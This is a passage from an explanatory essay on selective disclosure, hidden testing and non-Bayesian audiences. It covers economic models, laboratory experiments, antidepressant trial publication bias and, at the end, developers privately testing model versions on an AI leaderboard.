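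If the dean could see all his tests, the professor would choose one that good research always passes and bad research passes 3/8 of the time, which would earn him a small raise with probability 1/2. If he can run tests in private, he would be tempted to follow a pass with a conclusive test and hide a bad result, so the dean wouldn't trust the pass. His best alternative is a stricter test, which bad research passes only 1/16 of the time. A pass then raises the dean's credence to 4/5 and earns the professor the big raise, so he has no reason to test again. These figures imply a 25% chance of passing, although Lou's paper gives 40%. The professor's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.3, but the dean gets a more accurate test.

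Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, finds a similar pattern when the discloser chooses how much research to do. If the audience cannot observe his effort, he has to do more research than he otherwise would, and in equilibrium he discloses all the results. This leaves the discloser worse off, but the extra research can benefit society. A law that forces researchers to disclose all their results can therefore do harm by removing the reason for the extra work. Such a law is more attractive in other cases Henry identifies, where the discloser withholds evidence.

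*Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) studies a discloser who can acquire imperfect signals one after another and hide the bad ones. He can still persuade the audience if he shows enough good signals and each is precise enough. A rough calculation for the device suggests why. A faulty device needs 2.5 runs of the usual test, on average, to produce a pass, and a sound one needs 1.25. If each run costs the maker something, a long list of passes therefore costs twice as much to collect for a faulty device. But if he can show only a few signals and has too much at stake, he cannot persuade the audience, because he would be willing to keep testing until he had the few he needed.

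Herresthal (*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, 2022) considers a decision-maker who can withdraw a product and has a higher safety standard than the agent who tests it. The agent can exploit hidden testing only if the decision-maker is sufficiently inclined to keep the product, and in some of these cases both are better off than with observable testing. Herresthal found in an earlier version of the paper that the decision-maker does at least as well under hidden testing as under observable testing when the agent's preferences are far enough from her own.

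These results imply that hidden testing is less harmful than it looks, but only if the audience draws the right conclusions. The professor chooses the stricter test only because the dean would distrust a more lenient one.

### Tests that may produce no evidence

Shishkin (2022), in *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, combines the choice of a test with the uncertainty in Dye's model about whether the discloser has anything to publish. The test produces evidence only with some probability, called its reliability. The audience accepts the project if its expected quality exceeds a standard that only the audience knows.

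When reliability is low, the discloser chooses a plain pass/fail test, even though a more detailed one would cost no more. He would hide bad results anyway, so the audience would never see details about low quality. He also gains by grouping moderately good projects with excellent ones, as the prosecutor does with the innocent and the guilty. When reliability is high, he adds exact grades for a middle range of quality.

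Greater reliability raises the pass mark if the audience can see which test the discloser chose, but lowers it if the audience can see his choice only when he publishes the evidence. He sets a lower mark in the hidden case because a more reliable test makes the audience more suspicious of silence, so he loses more by having nothing good to publish. For pass/fail tests, the mark is always higher when his choice is hidden, but the gap between the two cases narrows as reliability improves.

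In *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, Escudé (2024) shows that limits on what a discloser can prove also affect what he tries to learn. If he can prove findings that are good enough to benefit him, then in equilibrium the audience learns everything he learned, and he influences the audience only by remaining ignorant of certain things. The audience does best if he can prove that the state is certainly good but can prove nothing about inconclusive findings. Partial evidence is then useless to him, so he finds out the whole truth.

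### Selected samples that help the audience

Selection can also help the audience when the discloser hasn't designed the test to influence them. One example in the University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* is whether an examiner should choose questions at random or let the candidate pick his favourites from a larger batch. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, compare the highest results from a larger sample with the same number of random results. Selection always helps the decision-maker under some distributions of the data and always harms her under others.

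In the simple version that Kirkegaard (2017) sets out in *Discussion of "Strategic Sample Selection"*, each result is the true state plus random noise. Suppose sound devices score 1 on average and faulty ones 0, and the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The buyer thinks the two conditions equally likely and sets the cut-off for acceptance that gives her the fewest errors:

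| What the buyer sees | Faulty devices accepted | Sound devices rejected | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random score | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| The better of two scores | 29% | 26% | 27% |
| Both scores | 24% | 24% | 24% |

The better of two scores is more useful than one random score because the highest of several normal draws varies less than a single draw. Here its standard deviation is about 0.83 instead of 1. The better score is also higher on average, but the buyer can correct for that by raising her cut-off from 0.5 to about 1.01. Seeing both scores is better still, so the result doesn't justify hiding one if the maker could publish both.

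The conclusion depends on the noise. With the usual pass/fail test, a report of one pass out of two was worth less to the buyer than a single result the discloser always publishes. In an early draft, Di Tillio and colleagues show that selection can harm the evaluator when the distribution has thick tails, meaning extreme values are fairly common. The highest score is then more likely to be a freak result.

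In these comparisons the buyer knows about the selection. If she mistook the better of two scores for a random one, she would keep her cut-off at 0.5, accepting 52% of faulty devices and rejecting only 10% of sound ones. Her overall error rate would still be 31%, but most of the errors would now favour the maker. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2023) tests a game of this kind in the laboratory and reports that participants playing researchers selected their samples much as the theory predicts, but those playing evaluators deviated from it significantly.

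## Audiences and evaluators who are not Bayesian

A reader can misjudge published results in two ways. She may understand the test but not how the discloser chose what to report. Or she may update her beliefs by a wrong rule, and so draw the wrong conclusion even from a complete record. Publishing every result solves the first problem but not the second.

### Readers who overlook selection

In the earlier example, the discloser sees two test results and reports one pass if there is at least one. A Bayesian audience that knows this rule has a credence in "sound" of 0.6 after a report and 0.1 after silence. A naive audience treats the report as the result of a single test and ignores silence, so its credence is 2/3 after a report and stays at 0.5 after silence. The discloser reports a pass 80% of the time, so the naive audience's credence averages 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.633.

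| Credence that the device is sound | Bayesian audience | Naive audience |
|---|---|---|
| After a reported pass | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| After silence | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Average if the device is sound | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Average if the device is faulty | 0.42 | 0.61 |

Even when the device is faulty, the naive audience becomes more confident, on average, that it is sound.

This audience still satisfies premise 1 under its own model. Suppose it believes that the discloser picks one of the two tests at random and publishes the result 80% of the time, regardless of the outcome. It then expects a published pass with probability 0.48, a published fail with probability 0.32 and silence with probability 0.2. Its expected posterior is 0.48 × 2/3 + 0.32 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.5. The average posterior under the true probabilities is 0.633, because the fails that the audience expects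 never appear.

The same is true of the reader in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* who averages the scores she sees. Her calculation follows from Bayes' rule if she has a normal prior, treats each published score as the truth plus independent normal noise, and ignores selection.

A naive reader of the device's results could discover her mistake by counting passes and fails across several reports, but not from a single report. She expects 40% of published results to be fails. If she reads reports on eight different devices, the probability under her model that all eight are passes is only 1.7%.

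The naive audience is a difficult case for premise 4. The discloser's choice affects its beliefs a great deal, since publishing both results would bring its average credence back to 0.5. But the audience learns nothing from his choice, because it assumes the choice is irrelevant. If he ran ten tests and reported one pass whenever there was one, he would have a pass to report for more than 99% of faulty devices. After such a report, a Bayesian's credence would be barely above 0.5, while the naive audience's would still be 2/3.

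### Cursed equilibrium

Many readers may allow for selection, but not enough. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) describes players who correctly predict how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. A number χ between 0 and 1 measures the mistake. When a player sees an action, her new belief is χ times her prior plus (1 − χ) times the correct posterior. At χ = 0 she is fully Bayesian, and at χ = 1 she infers nothing from what others do.

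Their introductory example is a used car on sale for $1,000. The car has a 1/2 chance of being a lemon, worth nothing to anyone. Otherwise it is worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. Only the owner of a lemon would sell at that price, so a rational buyer refuses. A cursed buyer thinks a car on offer is good with probability χ/2, so she values it at $1,500 × χ. If χ is above 2/3, she buys and always gets a lemon.

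The same mistake can stop disclosure from unraveling. Suppose a device's quality is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the discloser always has a result that he can publish free of charge. He ends up publishing everything if the buyer is Bayesian. If he withholds results below T, a cursed buyer's estimate after silence is χ/2 + (1 − χ)T/2. He is indifferent about publishing T when this estimate equals T, which gives T = χ/(1 + χ). At χ = 1/2 he can hide the worst third of results, and the buyer's estimate averages about 0.56 instead of 0.5. At χ = 1 the buyer treats silence as no news, like the buyer described earlier.

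Eyster and Rabin apply their model to politicians who can reveal or conceal past indiscretions. Rational voters would infer the worst from silence, so every politician would reveal their past. Cursed voters may think that good politicians also keep quiet, so even some politicians whose secrets are not very bad can conceal them.

The cursed buyer's average estimate rises because she makes her mistake only when no result is published. Her formula mixes the prior with correct posteriors in fixed proportions, which preserves the average, so if she also applied it to published results, her estimate would average 0.5. But she can verify a published result, so she overestimates the bad devices without underestimating any good ones.

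This buyer already knows how often disclosers stay silent, so counting reports would not help her. She would have to find out how good the silent disclosers' devices were. Eyster and Rabin suggest that full cursedness could persist where each generation of players sees how earlier ones behaved but not what they gained or lost. They are less sure that any such explanation supports intermediate values of χ, which they defend mainly because these values fit experimental data better than χ = 0.

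They also prove that cursedness does no harm when actions don't depend on private information. If the discloser always publishes the first of his two results, whatever it is, Bayesian, cursed and naive readers will all interpret it correctly. This rule gives a Bayesian slightly less information than reporting a pass whenever there is one, but it is safer for an audience that may overlook selection.

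### Wrong updating rules

Now suppose the device takes a single test and the discloser always publishes the result, so selection plays no part. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) brings together many of the updating rules economists have proposed for people who update incorrectly. In the most common one, which Grether introduced in 1980, a person raises the likelihoods to a power β and her prior to a power α before applying Bayes' rule. She overreacts to evidence if β is above 1 and underreacts if it is below 1. If α is below 1, she gives her prior too little weight, a mistake called base-rate neglect. Another common rule is conservative updating, in which she moves only partway from her prior to the correct posterior.

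For the buyer's test and a prior of 1/2, some of these rules give:

| Rule | After a pass (probability 0.6) | After a fail (probability 0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Square the likelihood ratio (β = 2) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Take its square root (β = 1/2) | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.498 |
| Move halfway to the correct answer | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The overreacting reader's average belief rises, although nobody has hidden anything from her, because this test is not equally accurate for sound and faulty devices. If 60% of sound devices and 20% of faulty ones passed, her average would instead fall to 0.48. It would stay at 0.5 with a test that was equally accurate for both. A discloser who can choose the test could therefore move such a reader's average belief slightly up or down while publishing every result.

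Base-rate neglect can have a much larger effect. Suppose a reader's prior is 0.1, but she takes the square root of her prior odds (α = 1/2), so she reasons as if they were 1:3 instead of 1:9. Her credence is 0.4 after a pass and 0.1 after a fail. Neither result lowers her credence below her prior, and her average credence is 0.23. Even a coin toss labelled as a test, which carries no information, would raise her credence to 0.25.

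Overreaction can also come from counting the same evidence twice. De Clippel and Zhang point out that someone who mistakes K copies of a result for K independent results updates as if β were K. If two newspapers report the same pass and the buyer thinks there were two tests, her credence will be 0.8. Suppose the discloser gets every pass into two newspapers and every fail into only one. The buyer's credence will average 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.58, even though he has withheld nothing. De Clippel and Zhang cite a proof by Levy, de Barreda and Razin that a sender who can combine enough correlated signals can get almost everything he wants from an audience that ignores the correlation.

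### Errors that leave the average unchanged

Like the cautious reader described earlier, the reader who moves halfway is wrong after either result but right on average. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, shows how much one can conclude from a correct average. He proves that a person could have reached a set of possible posteriors by conditioning on new information, even information she could not put into words, if and only if her prior is some weighted average of those posteriors. The weights are then the probabilities of the pieces of information.

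That conditioning implies a weighted average is the familiar martingale property. To prove the converse, Huttegger constructs the missing information. For the halfway reader, we take each posterior's weight and divide it between "sound" and "faulty" as that posterior does:

| | Information behind 0.583 (weight 0.6) | Information behind 0.375 (weight 0.4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
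| Faulty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

These numbers describe a test that 70% of sound devices and 50% of faulty ones pass. A perfect Bayesian who thought the test was this weak would have the same beliefs as the halfway reader.

The theorem makes the property necessary for learning. If all of a person's possible posteriors are above her prior, as the witch-hunters' were, no information could justify them. But Huttegger stresses that meeting this condition does not show that a person has learned anything. In an example he adapts from Dorst, a person will end up with one of two sets of beliefs, and whichever she has, she will be 90% confident that she has the other. Her beliefs about herself are plainly defective, but they still meet the condition if her prior is a suitable weighted average of the two sets.

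Because the theorem allows any weights, even the overreacting reader satisfies it. Her prior of 0.5 is a weighted average of 0.8 and 0.1, with weights of 4/7 and 3/7. She has the beliefs of a Bayesian who thinks that 91% of sound devices and 23% of faulty ones pass. Only someone who knows that the true probability of a pass is 0.6, not 4/7, can detect her error from her average. Even that check misses the halfway reader's error, because the weak test she seems to have in mind also has a pass rate of 0.6. Detecting it would require finding out which devices are sound, since two-thirds of those that pass are sound but she says 58%.

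A reader's beliefs alone may not show whether she has the wrong model of the test or the wrong rule for updating. A reader who overreacts to a result may be applying Bayes' rule correctly but overestimating the test's accuracy, in which case publishing the true accuracy would correct her. Publishing it would not help if she already knows the accuracy but squares the likelihood ratio when she updates.

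It is harder still to judge someone's reasoning from a single change of mind. Diaconis and Zabell showed, in a result Huttegger builds on, that when there are finitely many possibilities, conditioning could produce any change from one prior to one posterior unless the change gives positive probability to something that previously had none. To tell whether a reader is reasoning badly, we would need to know what she would have believed after the other possible results.

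### Decoding an evaluator's verdict

An evaluator may publish a conclusion instead of her data. Suppose she runs the buyer's test, squares the likelihood ratio when she updates, and publishes only her credence that the device is sound, which is 0.8 after a pass and 0.1 after a fail. A Bayesian reader who knows she does this can infer the test result from the figure she publishes, so his own credence should be 2/3 when she publishes 0.8 and 1/4 when she publishes 0.1. Her published credences average 0.52, while the reader's average 0.5.

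The same decoding works for many other mistakes. De Clippel and Zhang study rules under which a person's mistaken posterior depends only on her prior and the correct posterior, through what they call a distortion function. If no two correct posteriors lead to the same mistaken one, a reader can invert the function to recover the correct posterior. If the evaluator moves only halfway from a prior of 0.5, the reader doubles the verdict's distance from 0.5, which turns 0.583 back into 0.667. If the evaluator squares the ratio, the reader divides the odds in the verdict by the evaluator's prior odds and takes the square root. The reader can then apply the recovered ratio to her own prior. If she started at 0.8, a decoded pass brings her to 0.89.

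To do this, she must know the evaluator's prior. A published credence of 0.5 could come from an evaluator who started at 0.5 and found nothing, or from one who started at 0.2, saw a pass and squared the likelihood ratio.

A verdict is as useful as the data if different data always lead to different verdicts. If readers know that an evaluator always calls sound-looking devices faulty and faulty-looking ones sound, they learn as much from her as from one who gets them right. An evaluator who sees two test results and says "acceptable" if there is at least one pass loses information. Her readers should have a credence of 0.6 that the device is sound if she says "acceptable" and 0.1 if she doesn't, the same as when a discloser selectively reports one pass.

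Readers also lose information when they are unsure of the evaluator's habits. Suppose she is equally likely to be careless or careful. The careless evaluator runs one test and squares the likelihood ratio, while the careful one runs two and uses Bayes' rule. The careless evaluator announces 0.8 after one pass, and the careful one announces it after two. A reader who sees 0.8 should have a credence of 0.72, which is between the 2/3 that one pass supports and the 0.8 that two passes support. If the evaluator announces 0.1, the reader's credence should be 0.2. Only the careful evaluator can announce 0.4, so the reader can accept that number as it is. The reader's average credence is again 0.5.

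All this assumes that the reader learned the evaluator's habits from an independent source. In Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen's *Strategic Interpretations*, the sender can also influence how the receiver understands his messages. De Clippel and Zhang describe the sender as choosing the receiver's "dictionary", and say he can sometimes achieve complete persuasion this way.

### Designing tests for a biased audience

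A discloser who knows his audience's mistakes can design a test around them. De Clippel and Zhang show that Kamenica and Gentzkow's graphical method still works for updating rules with a distortion function, if the graph shows the discloser's payoff at each correct posterior when the audience acts on its distorted version of that posterior.

Take the clinic that starts at 0.5 and buys the device only if its credence reaches 0.8. Suppose it gains 1 from a sound device and loses 4 from a faulty one, which makes 0.8 the right cut-off. The maker designs the test and publishes the result. His best test passes every sound device and as many faulty ones as the clinic's updating rule allows:

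| How the clinic updates | Correct posterior needed for a sale | Probability of a sale | Clinic's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares the likelihood ratio | 0.67 | 0.75 | −0.50 |
| Bayes' rule | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Moves 75% of the way | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Moves 60% of the way | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Moves 50% of the way | none is enough | 0 | 0 |

A moderately conservative clinic does better than a Bayesian one because the maker has to offer it a more accurate test. At 60%, the clinic will buy only after conclusive evidence, so the maker has to offer a perfect inspection. De Clippel and Zhang find the same effect for a consumer biased against a product. Her actual payoff rises with her bias until the payoff reaches the best possible level. If her bias is stronger than that, a seller may be unable to persuade her at all.

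Conservatism helps the clinic only because the maker adapts to it. Suppose the only available test passes 90% of sound devices and 10% of faulty ones. A Bayesian clinic would buy after a pass and gain 0.25 on average. A clinic that moves only 60% of the way to the Bayesian posterior would reach a belief of just 0.74 after a pass, and would not buy.

De Clippel and Zhang prove that whether Bayesian audiences are easier to persuade than conservative ones depends on what the discloser wants and on the situation. More generally, for any two different updating rules with invertible distortion functions, the discloser sometimes does better with one and sometimes with the other.

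In their example, Abe gathers information for a manager who can give a new project to him, to Bob or to nobody. She thinks conditions are equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, and she will choose Bob if her credence that they are favourable rises above 4/5. Abe, who also wants the project to go ahead only in favourable conditions, has to keep his evidence weak enough to avoid losing the job to Bob. If the manager moves only 90% of the way to the correct posterior, he can give her more accurate evidence without pushing her credence above 4/5, and his expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.30. But when the discloser's payoff doesn't depend on the facts, as with the maker, a less conservative audience is always at least as good for him.

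### When withholding or adding results helps

Good's theorem applies only to people who update by Bayes' rule, and free evidence can harm the clinic that squares the likelihood ratio. Suppose a discloser publishes the result of the buyer's usual test. After a pass, this clinic's credence that the device is sound is 0.8, so it buys. Out of a hundred devices tested, it buys 40 sound and 20 faulty ones, for an average loss of 0.4 per device tested. Without test results it would buy nothing and lose nothing, so a well-meaning discloser could help it by withholding the result.

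He could also help the clinic by publishing more. If he added the result of a second, independent test, the clinic would buy only devices that passed both. It would get 32 sound devices and 8 faulty ones, and break even. If he instead published a single test that 90% of sound devices and 10% of faulty ones pass, it would gain 0.25 on average. Better evidence therefore helps this clinic more than silence does, and it still gives other readers, who may have different cut-offs or better updating rules, results they could use.

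A conservative audience may need to be shown the same conclusion more than once before it acts. The clinic that moves halfway has a credence of only 0.75 after a perfect inspection, so it does not buy. If another engineer repeats the inspection and gets the same result, the clinic moves halfway again, to 0.875, and buys. A Bayesian would learn nothing from the second inspection. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that a sender never gains by giving a Bayesian information in stages, but does gain with a conservative receiver in many of the settings economists have studied. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) also argues that gradual disclosure matters particularly when the receiver is not Bayesian.

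The simplest way to avoid misleading a naive audience is to publish every result. If disclosers refuse, a second discloser with the opposite motive can help. Suppose the maker and a rival each run the buyer's test a hundred times on the same device, and the maker publishes only passes while the rival publishes only fails. Together they publish about 80 passes and 20 fails if the device is sound, and about 40 passes and 60 fails if it is faulty. A reader who takes the share of passes at face value then gets roughly the true pass rate, which is 0.8 for a sound device and 0.4 for a faulty one.

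This works only if the space for a withheld result stays empty. If each side had twenty places to fill with results of its choice, readers would see twenty passes and twenty fails whatever the device's condition. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* proves a general version for a large body of evidence. If both sides draw their results from the same distribution, get equal space, and lose the space for any result they withhold, the average of the published results approaches the correct value. Selection still makes the reader's estimate less precise. By the paper's formula, her estimate of a sound device's pass rate is about as precise as if she had seen a random 74% of the results. If the two sides draw on different kinds of evidence, equal space may no longer give the right answer.

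## Selective disclosure in experiments, medicine and AI testing

Researchers who study real publications can rarely measure how badly readers interpret silence, because they, like the readers, cannot see the withheld results. In a laboratory experiment, researchers know every result the discloser had, so they can measure this.

### Silence in the laboratory

In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) had 324 people play a disclosure game for 45 rounds. In each round, a sender sees a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to a receiver or says nothing. The sender cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number. She earns more the closer she gets, and the sender earns more the higher she guesses. These are the conditions for unraveling, so senders should reveal every number above 1, and receivers should respond to silence by guessing 1.

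Senders disclosed about 95% of the 4s and 5s but withheld most of the 2s. Withholding a 2 benefited senders, because receivers guessed too high when a sender disclosed nothing. The experimenters also asked players what they thought the others were doing. On average, senders predicted receivers' guesses correctly. Receivers knew that almost nobody disclosed a 1, but they underestimated how often senders disclosed a 2 or a 3. They therefore overestimated the chance that a silent sender had one of these numbers.

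This mistake was hard to correct. In two versions of the game, players never learned which number a silent sender had. They kept the same role throughout in one version and switched roles at random in the other. Behaviour did not reach the unraveling prediction in either version, and many players who seemed sophisticated as senders were naive as receivers. In a third version, players switched roles and learned the true number after every round, and their behaviour eventually converged on the prediction.

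Towards the end of the second version, the experimenters told players how often senders had disclosed each number, which amounts to telling an audience the disclosure rule. Behaviour still did not fully match the prediction. This fits Eyster and Rabin's earlier suggestion that such mistakes could persist among people who see others' actions but not the resulting gains or losses.

The immediate feedback that worked in the laboratory is rare outside it. A diner may never learn the hygiene grade that a restaurant did not post, and Jin and colleagues report that most restaurants post their grades only when required to. They also cite evidence that film studios tend to withhold weaker films from critics before release, and that cinema-goers do not fully account for this.

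### Partial silence

An audience might find silence easier to interpret if it could compare it with something the same sender disclosed. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, tested this by giving some senders two secret numbers, each from 1 to 5. These senders could disclose both, one or neither, and the receiver guessed each number separately. A receiver who sees a 4 next to a blank has reason to suspect that the hidden number is low.

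Senders with two numbers disclosed 65% of them overall, compared with 57.2% for senders with one number, and revealed 33.4% of their 1s and 2s, compared with 16.5%. But receivers were no more suspicious of undisclosed numbers, and their guesses in both versions were close to 3, the average of all five numbers. If all five came up equally often, more than three-quarters of the undisclosed numbers in each version were 1s or 2s, so these guesses were much too high.

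Answers to the experimenters' questions about beliefs explain the extra disclosure. Senders with two numbers expected receivers to be more suspicious of a blank, so they disclosed more. Receivers got more information only because senders overestimated this suspicion. Senders who learned how receivers actually guessed would have reason to start hiding their 2s again.

### Hiding results and choosing among them

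In these two experiments, a sender could hide a bad number only by leaving a visible gap. A sender with many results can report a better one in its place. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) compares these two ways of misleading an audience, with 414 students at Columbia University and New York University as participants.

An urn is red or yellow with equal probability, and contains balls marked with four letters:

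| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red urn | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow urn | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

The sender sees the urn's colour and draws some balls from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. He can then show the receiver at most one or three of them, depending on the session. The receiver states her probability that the urn is red, and the sender earns more the higher it is. Both know how many balls he drew. In some sessions he draws only as many as he can show, so he can hide balls but not replace them with better ones. In others he draws 10 or 50.

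How much a ball tells the receiver depends heavily on how many balls the sender drew. Suppose he can show one ball and always shows his best. If he drew only one and it is an A, her credence that the urn is red should be 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. With ten draws, he will almost always have an A if the urn is red, but he will also have one 65% of the time if it is yellow, so her credence should be only 0.60. With 50 draws, he will almost certainly have an A from either urn, so her credence should stay at 0.50.

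Receivers who saw an A gave an average probability of 0.82 when the sender had drawn one ball and 0.64 when he had drawn 50. They understood that 50 draws made an A less impressive, but they did not lower their estimates enough. (The right answer for 50 draws was somewhat above 0.50, because some senders with a yellow urn chose not to show an A.)

Farina and colleagues measure the information in the disclosures by the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's stated probability. The next table gives the predicted correlation, the one a perfect Bayesian would have achieved given what senders actually did, and the one receivers achieved:

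| Balls the sender could show | Balls drawn | Predicted | Perfect Bayesian | Actual receivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

A receiver should learn more from the best three of ten balls than from three random ones, much as the better of two scores was more useful than one random score in the earlier example from Kirkegaard. The senders' choices contained this extra information, but the receivers' improvement from 0.59 to 0.62 is too small to distinguish from chance.

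With 50 draws, senders revealed much more than the theory predicts. Most showed their best balls whatever the urn's colour, but a minority did so only when the urn was red, and when it was yellow they avoided showing balls that would have misled the receiver. When senders could show three of 50 balls, 17% behaved this way. They earned an average of 51 points a round, while those who played much as the theory predicts earned 65. Farina and colleagues call this minority "deception averse", a type missing from models in which every discloser wants only to look good.

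Receivers overestimated the probability of a red urn by 10 to 15 percentage points when the sender showed nothing, and by about 5 to 12 points when he showed balls selected from a larger number. When the balls were unselected, their estimates were on average 5 points too high in one version and 3 points too low in the other. So a selected ball misled receivers about as much as silence did. But selection misled them more overall, because senders with 10 or 50 balls hardly ever stayed silent and almost everything they showed was selected.

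These receivers knew how many balls the sender had drawn and what he wanted, which is more than most audiences know about a discloser. They still made errors, and Farina and colleagues find that the pattern fits a mixture of Bayesian receivers and naive ones who take everything at face value.

People also neglect selection when nobody is trying to persuade them. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked participants to estimate an average when they could see only some of the relevant numbers, which were not a random sample. A substantial fraction averaged just the numbers they saw. Many of these participants did not think of the missing numbers at all, and the mistake was more common when the calculations were harder.

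### Testing the martingale property on real beliefs

All these experiments compare people's beliefs with the right answer, but *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) uses the martingale property to derive a test that needs only a record of how someone's beliefs changed. The test compares movement, the sum of the squared changes in a person's credence p, with the fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at a credence of 1/2 and zero when the person is certain. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

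The expected movement in the device buyer's belief from her first test is 0.042, the variance of her posterior. Her uncertainty starts at 0.25 and falls by the same amount on average, to 0.208. If she runs the test twice, the expected movement and the expected fall in uncertainty are both 0.072. For a reader who squares the likelihood ratio after each result, the expected movement over the two tests is about 0.185, but uncertainty falls by only about 0.140 on average. This reader's belief moves too far after the first result and often has to move back after the second.

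The test can miss errors. A single change of belief from a prior of 1/2 passes on average no matter how wrong the updating rule is, so the test works better on long records or on people who start from other priors.

Augenblick and Rabin apply it to the beliefs of individuals, algorithms and betting markets. Individual forecasters' beliefs about world events moved more than the fall in their uncertainty could justify. Premise 1 therefore reliably describes ideal reasoners but not people.

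### Antidepressant trials

In medicine, researchers can sometimes recover the withheld results, because a drug company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must give its trial results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of twelve antidepressants with what appeared in medical journals:

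| FDA's judgement | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| Total | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have found that 48 of 51, or 94%, were positive. The FDA judged only 51% of the trials to be positive. The drugs' average effect was also about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

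A Bayesian who knew these publication rates could have corrected for them. For a trial published as positive, her credence that the FDA also considered it positive should have been 37/48, or 0.77. For a trial she knew had taken place but could not find in print, it should have been 1/23, or 0.04, and for the three trials published as not positive, 0. Weighted by the number of trials in each group, these credences average 38/74, or 0.51, which is the true proportion of trials that the FDA considered positive.

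But a doctor who read only journals did not know the publication rates or that the 23 missing trials existed, so she could not draw a conclusion from their absence. The FDA's reviews contained the information, but someone had to compare them with the journals, trial by trial, to see the pattern. Turner and colleagues could not determine whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. This makes little difference to the doctor, who needs to know only the combined effect of the companies' and journals' choices.

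The eleven unfavourable trials that were published as positive show another form of selection. A trial usually measures several outcomes, and each can be analysed in several ways. The methods in these articles appeared to differ from those the researchers had specified in advance. Readers could not have detected this from a list of trials unless it also recorded the planned outcome and analysis.

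Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many trials to post their results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 41% of them on time and for 64% by the time of the study.

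Readers can use the register to see which trials exist, and an overdue result is a reason for suspicion. But so many results are late or missing that it is hard to judge how much suspicion is justified. Some sponsors may be hiding a failure, and others may just be disorganised. As in Dye's model, sponsors with something to hide benefit because readers can't distinguish them from sponsors who are silent for innocent reasons.

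### Private tests on an AI leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using a statistical method called Bradley-Terry. The difference between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes, and one with a 50-point lead about 57%.

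Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers could test several versions of a model anonymously on the site, see the scores in private and release only the version they preferred. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company whose own models appear on the leaderboard. From January to March 2025, the researchers collected about 5,800 contests between models and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private versions on the main leaderboard to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and ten to Google. These attributions are approximate because models do not always identify themselves correctly. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer that tested 27 versions then made one model public, which took second place.

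Choosing the best of several scores raises the expected published score. The winning version may have been lucky with its voters, or it may be better at pleasing them. The dispute that followed is largely about how much of the increase comes from luck and how much from ability.

#### Luck and real differences

Luck affects a score less as the number of votes grows. Singh and colleagues calculate that a score based on n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. If a developer submitted 50 identical copies of a model, their approximation gives the highest score an expected advantage of 17.7 points. This is slightly too high, since the exact expected maximum of 50 normal draws gives about 14. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the site's operator, LMArena, puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

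Singh and colleagues also simulated versions that differ in quality, and the gain was much larger. Their paper reports this gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in a summary of findings but about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text and an appendix. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary, and that the amount of variation was an arbitrary choice, unrelated to anything on the site.

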